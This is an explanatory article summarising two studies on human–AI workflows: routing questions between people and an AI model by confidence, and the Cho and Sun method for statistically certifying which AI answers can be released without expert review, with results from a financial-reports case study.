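A router, like any workflow that accepts unanimous answers, is more accurate than the AI alone only if it corrects more of the AI's answers than it makes wrong. Sending every item to people would correct Sonnet on 12.7% of the items but replace a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%. A useful router has to send people most of the items they would correct and leave Sonnet's answer in place on most of the items they would get wrong.

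Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, each with a particular set of questions, measure of confidence, way of rescaling it, and pairing of people with a model. One measure was the model's stated confidence, and another was how often it gave the same answer in five attempts. Within a set-up, they compared up to three routing rules:

- Choose whichever side is more confident.
- Choose the person if the model's confidence is below a cut-off.
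- Use both sides' confidence to estimate each side's chance of being right, and choose the higher.

Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The comparison is demanding because people were better on some sets of questions and the AI on others, and a router doesn't have that information in advance. Across all test items, the best rule for combining unaided people with Sonnet was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for perfect selection.

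The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini's. Agreement among human raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Rescaling the scores can make answers given 80% confidence correct 80% of the time on average, but it largely keeps the answers in the same order, so it does little to reveal which ones are wrong.

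Even a good measure of the AI's uncertainty would not be enough to decide which questions to refer to people, because people may find the same questions hard. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five attempts disagreed, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 17. On reasoning questions where its attempts disagreed, only Sonnet was right on 17 items and only people were right on 11. The AI can also be consistently wrong. On dangerous household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that people got right, so a router based on agreement between attempts kept Sonnet's answer.

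These failures were concentrated on the tasks where oversight matters most. Shi and colleagues compared two routers. One relied on agreement among a model's answers, and the other used a language model to read each question and choose who should answer. Both routers missed the same corrections in about 59% of the cases where human corrections were available on the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, but in only 3% to 4% on the other tasks.

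Routing worked better in the fact-checking study because people did better on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Shi and colleagues suggest returning to evidence without a verdict, or asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's advice, but they tested neither.

### Releasing answers without review

To skip human review for some of an AI's answers, an organization only has to know which answers are reliable enough to release, not where people are better than the AI. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for identifying those answers.

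In some workflows with two AI models, a *generator* proposes an answer and a *verifier* gives it a score from 0 to 1, along with feedback the generator can use to revise the answer in another round. A release rule sets a *threshold* for the score and a *round limit*. The first answer to reach the threshold is released without human review. If no answer reaches it within the round limit, a human expert takes over the task.

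Before using the workflow, the organization runs a pilot. For each pilot task, the method picks a threshold at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches it or the rounds run out. If an answer reaches the threshold, an expert labels it right or wrong. Each label counts toward every round limit that would have released the same answer.

Each combination of threshold and round limit is then a candidate rule. Suppose the organization accepts errors in at most 5% of released answers. For each candidate, Cho and Sun calculate the probability of seeing so few errors in the pilot if the true error rate were 5%, and they approve the candidate if that probability is very low. A bad rule is more likely to pass by luck when many candidates are tested, so they set a stricter standard than for a single test. With three thresholds and up to ten rounds, a ten-round rule is certain to pass if experts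 have checked 88 of its answers and found no errors, or 128 and found one. The organization uses the approved rule that appears to release the most answers. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

The chosen rule is guaranteed, with a probability of at least 90%, to have a true error rate of no more than 5% among released answers. The remaining 10% allows for an unlucky pilot. The guarantee holds for any generator and verifier, even if the verifier's scores are unreliable. But it assumes that the pilot tasks are typical of later ones, the experts' labels are right and neither model changes. A company that updates either model would need a new pilot, and the guarantee would not cover a model that behaved differently after the pilot.

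### Why more rounds may not improve quality

A higher round limit never reduces the number of answers released, but it can raise or lower their error rate. Cho and Sun give an example with three tasks. At a given threshold, one task passes in round 1 with a right answer, another in round 2 with a wrong answer, and the last in round 3 with a right answer. The error rate among released answers is 0% with a limit of one round, 50% with two and 33% with three. An extra round raises the error rate if the answers it adds are wrong more often than those already released, and lowers it if they are wrong less often.

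Both happened in their case study, which used questions about companies' financial reports. These are the results on a set of especially difficult questions:

| Threshold | Round limit | Questions released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.71% | 13.46% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.87% | 14.44% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.17% | 6.25% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.29% | 1.48% |

Across the wider set of questions, revision raised the generator's share of right answers from 53.60% in round 1 to 88.65% in round 10. But a rule releases the first answer that passes, and at the lower threshold this could be a wrong answer the generator would have corrected later.

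### The financial case study

For the main test, Cho and Sun used 7,495 questions to simulate pilots and another 1,000 to measure the results. They repeated each pilot 30 times with different questions. They also tried simpler rules that use no expert labels and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Release rule | Questions released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
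| Chosen with 1,000 expert labels | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Chosen with 3,000 expert labels | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Chosen with 5,000 expert labels | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.30% | 0.00% |

The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% happened because more pilots approved the same rule, not because the AI improved or the rule gradually loosened. With 1,000 labels, 3 of the 30 pilots approved a rule that required a score of 1.00 within ten rounds, and the other 27 approved nothing. With 5,000 labels, 29 pilots approved that rule, which releases 25% of the questions. An organization runs only one pilot, so it would probably release either 25% of the questions or none.

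So many labels are necessary because most of them apply to other rules. Answers reach the lower thresholds much more often, so at most about 130 of the first 1,000 labels would apply to the threshold of 1.00. If checking an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, it would take about 20,000 further questions to recover the expert time spent on 5,000 labels, unless the pilot questions needed answering anyway. On the especially difficult questions, 800 labels were never enough to approve a rule with a 5% error limit.

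The error rate of 1.20% comes from three errors in 250 answers. Cho and Sun started from the dataset's reference answers and improved the automatic grading. They then used an AI model to check the grades against the original reports and reviewed ambiguous cases themselves, without a panel of financial experts to label the answers. This review changed 45,275 of the 84,950 grades from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong. They also excluded 377 questions that had no reliable answer, which an office couldn't do with incoming work.

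### Higher accuracy or a limit on errors

Shi and colleagues wanted the most accurate answer on every case, so they judged a workflow by whether it beat both people and the AI. Cho and Sun wanted to limit errors among the answers that nobody reviews, and to release as many as possible within that limit. Their guarantee doesn't cover the cases that go to experts. If a rule released answers to 25% of the questions with 1.2% errors and experts got 10% of the others wrong, the workflow's overall error rate would be 7.8%.

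A workflow can meet a limit on AI errors without improving overall accuracy, and vice versa. Routing improved overall accuracy in the fact-checking study, but about 8% of the AI ratings it accepted without human input were wrong, so it would have exceeded a 5% limit. Sending every case to an expert always meets the limit, because no AI answers are accepted without human input, but accuracy is then the same as that of the experts alone.
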